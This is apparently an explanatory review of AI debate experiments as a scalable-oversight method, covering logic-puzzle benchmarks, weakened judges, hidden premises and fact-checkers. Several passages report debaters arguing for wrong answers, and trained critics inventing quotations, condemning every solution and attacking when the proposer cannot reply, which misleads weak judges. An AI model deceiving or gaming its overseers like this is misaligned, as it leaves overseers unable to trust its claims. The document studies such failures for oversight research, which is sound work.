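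An opponent becomes more useful when the question is whether the solution is unique. Without clue 6, the puzzle has more than one solution. A dishonest debater could present the original solution, which still passes every clue, and claim that no other exists. Checking that solution wouldn't expose the lie. The honest debater can expose it by presenting a second arrangement, in which Peter cooks and drinks tea in the first house, Eric takes photographs and drinks milk in the second, and Arnold gardens and drinks water in the third. The judge then checks this arrangement against five clues.

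The debaters could also argue about whether a solution exists. Suppose all six clues apply, along with a seventh, that the gardener is not in the first house. Now no arrangement works, and the honest debater can prove it. Clues 3 and 7 rule out the photographer and the gardener for the first house, so the cook lives there. Clue 4 then puts the milk drinker in the second house, which violates clue 6. The dishonest debater might offer the old solution and hope the judge overlooks clue 7, or insist that a solution exists without giving one.

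This proof is short because the puzzle is tiny. In a large puzzle, ruling out every arrangement may require a long series of cases, each with cases of its own. Nobody knows how to write a short proof of unsolvability for every unsolvable puzzle, and most complexity theorists think it is impossible. Proving that a solution is unique has the same problem, because it requires showing that no second solution exists.

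### Which puzzles leave work for debate?

Debate can help a judge more when the question is whether a puzzle has a solution than when the question is what the solution is. If a lone consultant claims that a large puzzle has no solution, the judge may have no practical way to check. In a debate, the opponent can refute a false claim by producing a solution. If the claim is true, every arrangement the opponent offers will break a condition, and the honest debater can point out which one.

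However, the opponent's failure to produce a solution is strong evidence only if the opponent is good at finding one. Suppose half the puzzles have solutions, and the debater arguing for "solvable" finds an existing solution with probability s. A judge that checks perfectly, and answers "solvable" only when it sees a working arrangement, will be right on all the puzzles without solutions and on a fraction s of the others. Its accuracy is:

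½ + ½s

In Wei and colleagues' analysis of written reasoning, o4-mini gave a valid arrangement for 73.2% of the solvable puzzles. At that rate, a judge following this rule would be right about 87% of the time. The estimate is rough because GPT-4o graded the reasoning and sometimes rejected valid answers.

The same analysis suggests that experimenters should require debaters to state an arrangement, so that the judge has something to check. Models often answered "solvable" without having found a solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right answer for 83.0% of the solvable puzzles but a valid arrangement for only 46.1%.

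Weak judges may also favour one answer regardless of the puzzle. On SATBench's hard puzzles, GPT-4o was right on 81.1% of the solvable ones and wrong on 81.1% of the unsolvable ones, so it seems to have leaned towards answering "solvable". An experimenter should therefore use equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable puzzles and report the judge's accuracy on each kind. Otherwise debate might appear to help only because it made the judge answer "unsolvable" more often.

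The number of solver conflicts is a rough guide to choosing puzzles that have no solution, because each conflict is a dead end that a complete proof has to cover. If the solver hits no conflicts, the honest debater can write out the whole proof, and so could a consultant. If it hits hundreds, the proof probably won't fit in the debate, and the judge has to rely on the opponent's failure to find a solution.

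Even questions about complete solutions could be useful if the judge doesn't check carefully. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt each ZebraLogic puzzle 32 times, and at least one attempt was correct for 60.3% of the puzzles. They then used a reward model, which scores responses, to choose among the attempts. Its choice was correct for only 33.9%, barely better than GPT-4o's 31.7% with a single attempt. A simple program that checked each attempt against the clues would have found every correct grid.

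That reward model was small and designed mainly for chat, so a better judge might do well if told to check the clues one by one. Either way, the baseline for this kind of question should be how often the judge can tell correct grids from incorrect ones without any debate, not how often it can solve the puzzles itself. Each incorrect grid should break only one clue, so that the judge has to check every clue.

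### Do solvers make the puzzles pointless?

A model that can write code can translate the conditions into a formula and give that to a solver instead of searching for a solution itself. Sun and Meel trained Qwen3.5-9B to do this in their project SAT-RL. They started with examples of correct solver programs, then trained the model on SATBench with rewards for right answers and for formulas logically equivalent to the ones behind the stories.

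After training, the model answered 97.2% of the held-out puzzles correctly. Its starting score of 14.1% exaggerates the improvement, since most of its answers before training were unreadable. But the final score was higher than Claude Sonnet 5's 93.0%, and 94% of the trained model's formulas were equivalent to the originals. A small model with a solver therefore leaves little need for debate on SATBench.

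An experimenter can ban tools, but then the ban is partly why the puzzles are hard for the judge. Such an experiment could still show whether a judge can benefit from arguments it couldn't have produced. It wouldn't show that debate is a practical way to answer SATBench puzzles, because a solver is more accurate and takes less compute. The puzzles would stand in for questions that no solver can handle, such as whether a long plan has a hidden flaw, though success on the puzzles may not carry over to those questions.

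A solver's answer also depends on a correct translation. If a model had written the wrong rule for Dr. Brown, the solver would have solved a different puzzle. Debaters could argue about the translation and narrow their dispute to one sentence, which a weak judge could compare with the original. This works better for problems that started as ordinary text. On *HyperLogic*'s hardest dataset, the ability to run code raised Claude Opus 5's score from 15.6% to 55.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 13.7% to 40.3%, so both models still made many mistakes that debaters could argue about.

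### Can a judge practise its way out of the gap?

Developers can use the same generators to train models, and Liu and colleagues built SynLogic for this purpose. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B from 2.8% to 44.4% on new problems from SynLogic's easier version, and Qwen2.5-32B from 1.6% to 52.9% on the harder one. A judge trained this way could lose much of the weakness that made it useful.

Increasing the difficulty can keep a gap open for longer. *SLR* (Helff, Omar et al., 2025) generates tasks in which a model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must find a rule that separates them. For example, every eastbound train might have a long car. The tasks have 20 levels, and higher levels generally involve more trains, longer rules and more kinds of property.

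Training on these levels raised Llama 3.1 8B from 7% to 54% on easy tasks, but only from 0% to 18% on medium ones and from 0% to 5% on hard ones. GPT-5 scored 72% on the medium tasks, so it would still have led the trained model by 54 points. These tasks involve finding rules instead of applying them, so they are only indirect evidence about puzzles like ZebraLogic.

A debater that has practised on these puzzles may also have memorised them rather than understood them. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on knights-and-knaves puzzles, then changed one statement, or part of one, so that the answer was different. Their memorisation score is the share of all puzzles that a model solves in the original form but does not solve consistently after a small change. It reached about 50% on the eight-person training puzzles. When the researchers reversed the roles so that knights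 lied, the models got almost every puzzle wrong.

The training also improved the models' accuracy on new puzzles, including puzzles with a different number of people, so they had learned to reason as well as to remember. An experimenter could use the same test on a debater by changing a puzzle so that its correct answer changes. If the debater still gives the old answer, it probably can't defend its answers by reasoning.

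### What ARC-AGI-2 adds and loses

For the logic part of their 2026 debate study, Elasky and colleagues used ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. An answer is correct only if every cell matches the hidden target.

Elasky and colleagues looked for the hardest problems that a program could grade, and found large gaps between debater and judge on ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the 120 problems, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 60.5%, while its judge, Opus 4.5, solved 28.8%. These gaps of 50 and about 32 points were much wider than the study's gaps of 9 to 13 points on programming problems.

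But ARC-AGI-2 tests *induction*, inferring a general rule from examples, while PrOntoQA and ZebraLogic test *deduction*, in which the conclusion has to follow from the premises. A debater can refute a proposed rule by showing that it fails on one of the examples, but can't prove a rule right by showing that it fits them all, because more than one rule can fit.

Suppose each example contains a single block, which is red and turns blue. The new grid has a red block and a larger green one. One debater argues that red blocks turn blue, and the other argues that the largest block turns blue. Both rules fit every example. A careful designer would add an example to rule one of them out, but no finite set of examples can exclude every alternative. The judge may have to decide which rule is more natural, with no single inference to check.

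Switching to ARC-AGI-2 also means losing the puzzle generator, so experimenters can't produce new problems at a chosen difficulty. With only 120 problems, scores are imprecise. For a model that solves 60% of them, the usual 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 9 percentage points.

ARC-AGI-2 is now close to saturation too, with a top score of about 95% in OpenAI's own results table from September 2026. In proposer-critic debate, a proposer that scores 62.5% on the 120 problems gives the critic 45 wrong solutions to catch, but one that scores 95% gives it only six. The problems could still be useful if experimenters assigned one debater a wrong answer to defend and the judge remained weak.

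SLR also tests induction. Its generator can produce new tasks at a chosen level of difficulty, and its checker accepts any rule, even an unexpected one, that fits all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones. GPT-5 solved only 46% of the hard tasks. But a judge can test a proposed rule by applying it to each train, so a debate about an SLR task has the same weakness as a debate about a completed grid.

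## What does a deliberately weakened judge show?

An experimenter who wants to keep the old problems can choose a weaker judge instead. This is easy and restores plenty of headroom, even on PrOntoQA. But a judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to follow an argument about it. A human supervisor would more often understand the argument but lack the time or skill to produce it.

### Four ways to weaken a judge

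| Method | What the judge loses | What it mostly keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Reasoning, knowledge and some ability to follow complicated text | The style and habits of current models |
| Older model | Everything that newer training added, including better reasoning | The abilities of a model that once led the field |
| No written reasoning | The chance to work through several steps before answering | Knowledge and understanding of single sentences |
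| Cap on reasoning tokens | Any working that doesn't fit under the cap | Short checks |

A model that writes out its reasoning can record an intermediate result, such as "Alex is a tumpus", and build on it. Without that record, it has to do all the work internally before it gives its verdict. A cap on written reasoning still allows some recording, so in principle the experimenter can set the cap high enough for the judge to check one step but too low for the judge to find a whole proof.

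Using an older model as the judge is closest to how developers might use debate. Dan Valentine, who had worked on debates about hidden passages, wanted to see GPT-4 judge debates between GPT-5 debaters, with the judge and debaters seeing the same material. If the debates didn't raise GPT-4's accuracy on tasks where GPT-5 alone did much better, he would count that against debate.

### How much headroom a small model restores

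In their study of sudden collapses in reasoning, Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on the five-step problems in PrOntoQA and the depth-five problems in open-world ProofWriter. The last column is an estimate of how many problems the model really solved with written reasoning, assuming it guessed at random on the rest.

| Dataset | No written reasoning | Written reasoning | Guessing | Solved without guessing |
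|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 55.2% | 67.6% | 50% | about 35% |
| ProofWriter | 44.2% | 55.2% | 33% | about 33% |

ProofWriter looks much harder than PrOntoQA in the raw scores, but almost all of the difference comes from its third answer option, "unknown", which makes guesses less likely to be right. After correcting for guessing, the model solved about a third of the problems in each dataset with written reasoning, and about 10% in PrOntoQA and 16% in ProofWriter without it.

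Perfect help could therefore add 32 points to this judge's accuracy on PrOntoQA, or 45 if the judge writes no reasoning. Frontier models from 2025 scored close to 100% on problems of up to three steps, so a strong debater would probably be much more accurate than the judge on five-step problems.

Light fine-tuning doesn't remove this headroom. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on PrOntoQA, it scored 69.4% with written reasoning, less than 2 points higher than before. Their own training method, which moves from simple to complex problems, reached 72.0% on PrOntoQA and 60.7% on ProofWriter. Tafjord and colleagues showed in 2020 that heavier training can raise scores far more, so the experimenter should still check what the judge was trained on.

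These scores establish that the judge needs help. They don't establish that it can use any.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini as judges of GPT-4o

The online post *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* reports one of the more encouraging results for weak judges. Its questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics, chemistry, law and history. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible of the nine wrong options, leaving that option and the correct answer for the debaters to defend.

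Each debate had three turns. The debaters wrote their opening statements independently, then replied to each other after reasoning on a private scratchpad. In some debates, both sides drafted four versions of every turn, and GPT-4o chose the best.

The experimenters fine-tuned each judge on 500 complete debates along with the correct answers. They compared it with a "blind" judge, the same model fine-tuned on the same questions and answers but without the debates. This baseline helps separate the effect of the debates from anything the judge learned from the questions themselves, such as the kind of wrong option that Claude tends to pick. Both judges follow earlier work at Anthropic. Anthropic (2023) describes a judge trained extensively on debates between a fixed set of debaters, using questions with known answers.

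The test used 1,000 questions. The experimenters ran each debate twice, swapping the debaters' order, and averaged the results to reduce the effect of any preference for the first or second position.

| Judge | Blind | Debaters same as judge | GPT-4o debaters | GPT-4o debaters, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 69.75% | 73.15% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 77.65% | 79.25% | 79.75% |
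| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 82.85% | – | – |

The post summarises the gain for the weak judges as about 6 points. For GPT-3.5, that figure depends on choosing the best of four drafts, since ordinary debates added only 4 points. GPT-4o mini gained a little over 6 points either way.

As a judge, GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from debates between copies of itself, so its improvement seems to depend on having stronger debaters. GPT-4o mini gained 4.65 points from debates between its own copies, and replacing them with GPT-4o added only another 1.6 points, so most of its gain had little to do with a capability gap.

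Some of the difference from the blind judge's result may have come from the debaters' extra reasoning. The debaters had scratchpads, while the blind judge learned to answer directly, apparently without working through the question first. A fairer baseline would let the blind judge reason in writing too.

MMLU-Pro also mixes reasoning with knowledge. On a law question, GPT-4o might win by stating a rule that GPT-3.5 never learned, rather than by helping GPT-3.5 follow a difficult inference. A logic problem with invented categories would separate the two.

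The judge needed training to benefit from debates. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 was no more accurate than the blind judge, even with the strongest debaters. Training it on debates from a mixture of debaters, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, also failed. The experimenters suspect that the judge learned to ignore debates when many of them were poor.

They also found that the trained judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. A commenter suggested that unfamiliarity alone could make the judge less accurate on debates between weaker models, since it had trained on debates between GPT-4o debaters. Charlie George replied for the team that the debaters' ratings stayed about the same when an untrained judge decided the winners, but accepted that this didn't remove the problem. The objection applies to the trend across debaters, but doesn't explain why judges did better with GPT-4o's debates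 than with none.

### Mathematics debates without training

Experiments that only prompt existing models have been less successful. In one set of debates about GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, the experimenters generated 100 wrong answers with worked solutions, so each judge had to choose between a right solution and a wrong one.

The experiment had four judges (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and seven debaters, ranging from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each judge answered alone, after a consultancy and after a single-turn debate. Every debater also faced every other, and the experimenters rated them from the results, as chess players are rated.

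Debate did only slightly better than consultancy, and it didn't consistently improve on the judge's own answers. More persuasive debaters didn't lead to more accurate verdicts. These results largely match Kenton and colleagues' 2024 findings.

With 100 problems, the experiment could easily miss a small benefit, because the usual 95% interval around an accuracy of 80% would be about plus or minus 8 points. GPT-4o was also probably among the best debaters at mathematics, yet it ranked last of the seven when Llama 2 7B was the judge and fifth when GPT-4o itself was. Its skill at solving problems had not given it an advantage in arguing about them. If a judge rates a strong model's arguments no higher than a weak one's, lowering the judge's solo accuracy won't make the test more informative.

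### Comprehension or oversight?

Suppose two debaters disagree about a 50-step proof, and the honest one points out that step 31 misquotes a premise. A person who would need an hour to write the proof can check the quotation in seconds. A small model may fail to connect the objection to the right premise, or may attribute it to the wrong debater. If the model then picks the wrong side, the experiment measures its reading comprehension and shows little about whether the person could have supervised the debaters.

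A weak judge's success can also be misleading if the judge has learned to favour the debater who sounds more confident and that debater is usually the honest one.

Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from *research update rl on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (Wells et al., 2026), which compares a weak judge with a strong one in otherwise similar training runs. The debaters were two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct. One proposed a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and the other criticised it. The weak judge was Llama 3.1 8B, and the strong judge was the same Qwen model as the debaters.

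With the Qwen judge, all the training methods improved the proposer's accuracy by similar amounts, because the judge was almost perfect at recognising correct solutions from the start. Using the weaker Llama judge made differences between the methods visible. Debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the true answers.

But in the longer version of the debate, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and sometimes to agree at first and then attack in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The Qwen judge had the same problem, but it developed more slowly and was less severe, so poor comprehension can't fully explain it. The proposer's accuracy kept rising anyway. These results come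 from one random seed, and the team had spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the baseline.

Weak judges can also be too trusting. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an AI judge that believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. Such a judge makes consultancy look terrible and debate look good by comparison. The speaker's team later trained a judge whose confidence matched its accuracy better, and still found that stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts.

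Kenton and colleagues answer the objection differently, arguing that the model may not be standing in for anyone. In their post about the 2026 training experiments, they expect current models to judge the training of the next generation, partly because a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, too many for a person to read in time. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol. If so, a judge's failure to follow arguments is a real defect in the oversight system.

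This answer is reasonable, but it limits which judges are worth testing. No developer is likely to have Qwen2.5-7B supervise a frontier model. Wells and colleagues suggest that developers may want to use the most capable model available as the judge, since recent models seem no less aligned than older ones. The capability gap would then matter mainly for people, who would have to check some of the narrow claims at the end of a debate and train the judge on them.

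### Does a strong model with little room to reason do better?

A strong model with a small reasoning budget looks like a closer match for a busy person. It has the knowledge and vocabulary to understand an objection but can't work through the whole problem. Two experiments from 2026 come close to testing this.

In the first experiment, Kenton and colleagues turned off written reasoning in their usual judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. They then used it to train a stronger model on competition-style mathematics. They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it.

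The weakened judge's verdicts were least reliable when it saw only a solution, more reliable when a critic replied, and most reliable when the proposer could then answer the critic. With that extra turn, the proposer became almost as accurate as it had under the ordinary judge with one critique. The extra turn made no difference under the ordinary judge, so debate helped more when the judge was weaker.

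However, the weakened judge was easy to fool. In debates without the extra turn, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge tended to believe it. A busy person could catch an invented quotation by looking back at the solution. Removing the judge's working seems to have made it read less carefully as well. When the proposer could reply, the judge went back to discussing the mathematics, although both debaters still used capital letters and bluster.

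Their judge also had to decide whether the final answer was correct, so finding a flawed step wasn't always enough. It might still have to work out the answer, which a judge with almost no budget can't do. Logic problems could reduce this difficulty if the two debaters have to prove opposite answers, because the judge then only has to decide which proof is valid.

The second experiment is Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization*. Its judge, Qwen3.6-35B, could output only "yes" or "no", and the researchers used the probability of each word as its score. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with hidden reasoning turned off. For each problem, the researchers sampled many solutions and critiques, then favoured the ones that scored best for each side. They used this as an approximation of training that needs less compute, and measured how often the favoured solutions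 were correct.

On ten programming problems, favouring the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this effect. The researchers then repeated the test, but had the same judge reason in writing and sampled it eight times per debate. The results barely changed, except that the judge did better than before when it had no critic. More turns from the stronger model helped more than extra reasoning by the judge.

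A one-word judge may be able to stand in for a judge that reasons, at least for comparing debate formats on a few programming problems. But a published example from the experiment shows that a correct verdict doesn't mean the critique was correct. A program had to compute how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point on a star with N arms of length M, starting from the centre. It used the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which gives 6 for two arms of length one. The most effective critique argued that the right answer was 4, when it is actually 5, and the judge gave the program essentially no chance of being correct.

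The right answer is 5. The first step reaches the end of one arm, and reaching the other end takes four more steps on average. The formula is wrong, so the judge reached the right verdict, but the counterexample that convinced it was also wrong. A weaker critique of the same program miscalculated the answer as 6, which agreed with the formula, and left the judge slightly in favour of the program. The judge could write only one word, so it couldn't check either calculation. An experiment that records only verdicts would count the correct verdict as a success for oversight.

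Neither experiment isolates the effect of the reasoning budget, because both judges were also weaker models than the debaters. The debates between equally capable models come closer. In the GPT-4o post, the debaters had scratchpads and the judge apparently didn't. The gains of 3 points for GPT-4o, which was not statistically significant, and 4.65 points for GPT-4o mini may therefore roughly measure how much extra reasoning by the debaters helps. In the 2024 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a similar disadvantage as judge and did worse after debates than alone.

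A better test would use one strong model in every role and vary only the judge's token limit. It would also compare debate with a consultancy whose transcript is the same length, because a judge that can't write its own working may use the debaters' text as a substitute. Without this control, debate might appear to help when any competent worked solution would have helped as much.

### Judges and debaters from the same family

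Elasky and colleagues tested only pairs of models from the same family, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash. Such models often learn from similar data by similar methods, and may make the same mistakes.

If the debaters tend to fail on the same problems as the judge, the maximum gain from debate could be smaller. Suppose the judge alone is wrong on 30% of problems and the debaters on 10%. If their mistakes are independent, the debaters can solve nine-tenths of the problems the judge gets wrong, so perfect use of their help would add 27 points to the judge's accuracy. If the debaters fail only on problems the judge also gets wrong, it would add 20. The solo scores are the same in both cases, so the experimenter has to compare the answers problem by problem to tell which case applies.

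A mistake can also go unchallenged when the debaters and the judge all share it. If all three treat "not proved" as "false" in open-world ProofWriter, a critic that can choose its own position may agree with a wrong answer.

A judge may find arguments from its own model family easier to follow, or more appealing. In the GSM8K debates, GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, and Llama 2 7B sided most often with Llama 2 13B. The experimenters call this some evidence of self-preference. But GPT-4o also rated GPT-3.5 Turbo highest, above the GPT-4o debater, so GPT-3.5 Turbo may have argued in a way that several judges favored.

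Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and debaters have similar designs and training, and that a person overseeing a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways. Using a judge from another model family partly addresses this. The Arcadia researchers had Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma models judge debates between Claude models and saw broadly the same effects of adding a critic. But these are all language models trained on much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence about how human judges would behave.

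### How human judges fail

The experiment with human judges by Michael and colleagues gives a better idea of what a model would have to imitate. They selected questions that most readers got wrong with only 45 seconds to read the story, but that every reader with unlimited time got right. The hurried readers understood English well, so lack of time alone was enough to create a large gap.

The judges in the debates couldn't see the story, so their main disadvantage was a lack of information. The scoring also discouraged extra rounds. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who was 80% confident in the right answer would therefore benefit from another round only if it raised that confidence above about 83%.

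Many of the human judges' mistakes seem to come from haste. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so the debaters had no chance to correct them. In 46%, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but stopping too early needs a different remedy from the problem in Kenton and colleagues' failed PrOntoQA debates, where the judge often didn't act on a valid objection.

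Better judges didn't guarantee a benefit from debate either. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, people were no more accurate after debates than after consultancies. The team thought GPT-4 might not yet be skilled enough at arguing or deceiving for a difference to appear. In a newer study by Carro and colleagues, debate helped people but made small open models worse, so results from those models alone would have wrongly suggested that debate wouldn't help people.

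Both human studies depended heavily on facts the judges didn't have, which came from an unseen story in one and obscure developments in the other. A logic problem would allow a cleaner comparison. People could get two minutes to work on a 20-step problem before reading the debate, and model judges could get token limits that match their solo accuracy to people's. If debate then improved both groups' accuracy by similar amounts, and both failed on similar debates, that would be some reason to trust the models as substitutes for human judges.

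## Can hidden premises or tools supply the gap?

An experimenter can also use the same model as debater and judge, and give only the debaters something extra, such as a text the judge can't see or a program that solves logic problems. The judge can then follow an argument as well as the debaters can, which avoids the comprehension problems of a weak judge. The hidden text creates an information gap, while the solver gives the debaters an advantage on a problem that everyone can see in full, although it doesn't make them better at reasoning.

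### Debates about a hidden story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known results with hidden text. Its questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset, and concerned science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. The debaters read the whole story, while the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debaters' arguments.

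A judge in this position can't tell a real event in the story from an invented one, so Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a quotation tool. When a debater marked a passage as a quotation, a program searched the story for those exact words, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and labelled the quotation as verified or unverified. Khan and colleagues instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations.

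Each debate had three rounds, and each debater could write up to 150 words per round. A consultant could write up to 300, so that longer arguments wouldn't give debate an advantage. GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and the consultant and submitted the most persuasive of 16 drafts each time.

| Condition | Model as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| No story and no help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
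| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge reads the story | 92.5% | at least 89% (estimated) |

For the model, debate closed about 60% of the gap between knowing nothing about the story and having read it. Khan and colleagues didn't test people who had read the story, so the estimate for that group comes from the dataset's creators.

Kenton and colleagues repeated the design in 2024 with different models and added two tasks. In one, the debaters read a Wikipedia article and argued over a yes-or-no question about it. In the other, they argued over a graduate-level science question, and the hidden text was an expert's explanation of the right answer. Across the three tasks, debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy. Every judge except Gemma 7B was also more accurate with debate than when answering alone without the text.

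Every judge, even a weak model, did best when it read the text itself instead of relying on other models' arguments about it. If a developer can show the judge the evidence, that is the better option.

Debate also stopped outperforming consultancy when the consultant could choose which answer to defend. The consultant chose correctly 88% of the time on these tasks, and the judges were more accurate with its help than in debates where one side made the same choice.

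### Finding evidence or following an argument?

Kenton and colleagues object that hiding a text limits the judge artificially. They argue that future AI systems will probably differ from people in many abilities, including mathematical and logical reasoning, and that hiding one document reproduces few of these differences. They also doubt that human overseers will usually have a tool that verifies evidence so neatly.

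Some of Khan and colleagues' results support this criticism. The model judge was more accurate when it saw only quotations than when it saw quotations and arguments together. It did worse with arguments alone, because the dishonest side could lie more easily. More rounds of debate didn't improve accuracy either, although they should let debaters expose the flaws in each other's reasoning. Thirteen of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

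The mistakes also mostly concern evidence. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of the debates, and in 67% of those cases the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. Only 2% of the mistakes involved an invalid inference by the judge, whereas logical errors explained nearly all the failed PrOntoQA debates that Kenton and colleagues read. The judge in those debates was a model, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the two tasks test different things.

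*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defends the design on the opposite ground, arguing that a judge without the text has to decide from the arguments alone, which makes the outcome more sensitive to reasoning skill. This judge can't ignore the debate and solve the problem itself, but finding a decisive quotation is part of arguing well here, and the quotations-only result suggests that finding one matters more than the reasoning around it.

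Khan and colleagues give a more practical defence of hiding the story from the judge. They had first tried debates with nothing hidden, using GPT-4 as both debater and judge on ten benchmarks. Debate did worse than the best non-debate method on nine of them. Claude 2 also failed to improve when it judged debates between GPT-4 debaters. On a very hard set of science questions, the debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to argue well. Hiding the story gave the team a large, measurable gap and let them use their strongest model as the judge.

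The stories also made it easier to argue for a wrong answer. On ordinary exam questions, a model assigned the wrong answer often conceded or admitted the errors in its own case. A long story usually contains a few passages that seem to support the wrong answer, and the dishonest debater can cite them.

This makes the design well suited to studying selective evidence. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, they had failed to get the consultant to reveal a key passage. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that passage. A manager who can't read everything an AI system has read faces a similar problem.

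### Hiding premises in a logic problem

A search found no debate experiment that hides some of a logic problem's premises, so the example here is only an illustration. It uses a shortened version of the PrOntoQA problem about Alex. The debaters and the judge can all see these premises:

- Alex is a zumpus.
- All zumpuses are tumpuses.
- All tumpuses are wumpuses.
- All impuses are dumpuses.
- No dumpus is hot.
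- Every yumpus is hot.

The judge has to decide whether Alex is hot. Only the debaters can see the premise that all wumpuses are impuses. Working alone, the judge can establish that Alex is a wumpus, but then it has to guess.

Suppose the honest debater quotes the hidden premise, and the dishonest debater claims that all wumpuses are yumpuses. Without a way to check quotations, the judge can't choose between them, however well it reasons, because both claims fit everything it can see. If a program confirms that only the honest debater's quotation is real, the judge can finish the proof in three easy steps. The verdict depends much more on the program than on the judge's reasoning.

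The judge doesn't need an opponent in this case either, because a single adviser who has to supply a complete proof from verified premises would be enough. In ordinary logic, adding premises can't undo a valid proof, so the judge can ignore whatever else is hidden as long as the premises don't contradict each other.

An opponent becomes useful in the closed-world version of ProofWriter, where anything without a proof counts as false. Suppose the judge can see that Erin is young and that anyone young and not kind is big. The hidden premises are that Erin is patient and that anyone patient is kind. A dishonest debater argues that nothing makes Erin kind, so she counts as not kind and must be big. Every step looks right to the judge. A lone consultant could leave out the hidden premises, but in a debate the honest debater can refute the argument by quoting them to show that Erin is kind.

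The judge's options depend on the kind of claim a debater makes:

| Claim | What the judge can do |
|---|---|
| A hidden premise exists | Look at the result of the quotation check |
| A conclusion follows from the quoted premises | Check the reasoning |
| No hidden premise changes the answer | Rely on the opponent to quote one if it exists |

The experimenter can set the size of the gap quite precisely. Suppose the experimenter hides each premise with probability h, and a proof needs n premises. The judge then has everything it needs with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. If it guesses between two answers whenever a premise is missing, its accuracy with perfect reasoning is:

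½ + ½(1 − h)ⁿ

The full Alex proof uses six premises, so hiding a quarter of the premises would limit even a perfect reasoner to about 59%. A newer model would do no better, which makes this gap far more stable than one that depends on proof depth. But a perfect reasoner would also need the debaters' help as much as a mediocre one does. An improvement after debate would show that the judge received the missing premises, but it would be little evidence that the judge can oversee a better reasoner.

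Even then, the experimenter must choose carefully which premises to hide. If the hidden premise is "no dumpus is hot", the only premise about heat left for the judge to see is the distractor about yumpuses. A judge that has learned how the generator uses distractors could reverse that premise and get the right answer without any proof.

### Can a few fact-checks make a judge worse?

In many real cases, a judge could check some of the debaters' claims but not all. One experimenter tested this with debates about fictional worlds. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three imaginary continents, including their politics and history. The experimenter then generated 106 questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, that required combining several facts. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened an alliance's economy.

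Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated each question three times, 318 debates in total. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It never saw the description, but it could ask a fact-checker whether the text supported a claim. The fact-checker, another copy of the 70B model, had the description and could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

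| Fact-checks allowed | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% (39 debates) | not tested |

Both judges did worst with two fact-checks, when the dishonest debater won 7.5 percentage points more often than with none. For the 70B judge, lost debates rose from about 6 to 30, which is unlikely to be chance. The smaller changes for the 8B judge could be noise. The perfect score with 20 fact-checks is also weak evidence, because if the judge's true error rate were still 5.3%, it would have about a 12% chance of getting all 39 debates right.

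The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without fact-checks and wrong with them. For the 70B judge, the fact-checker had rejected a true or roughly true claim by the honest debater in about 60% of these cases. For instance, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government body had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, and the fact-checker answered "no".

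About 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes had a different cause. The judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then treated the confirmation as a reason to believe that debater's answer.

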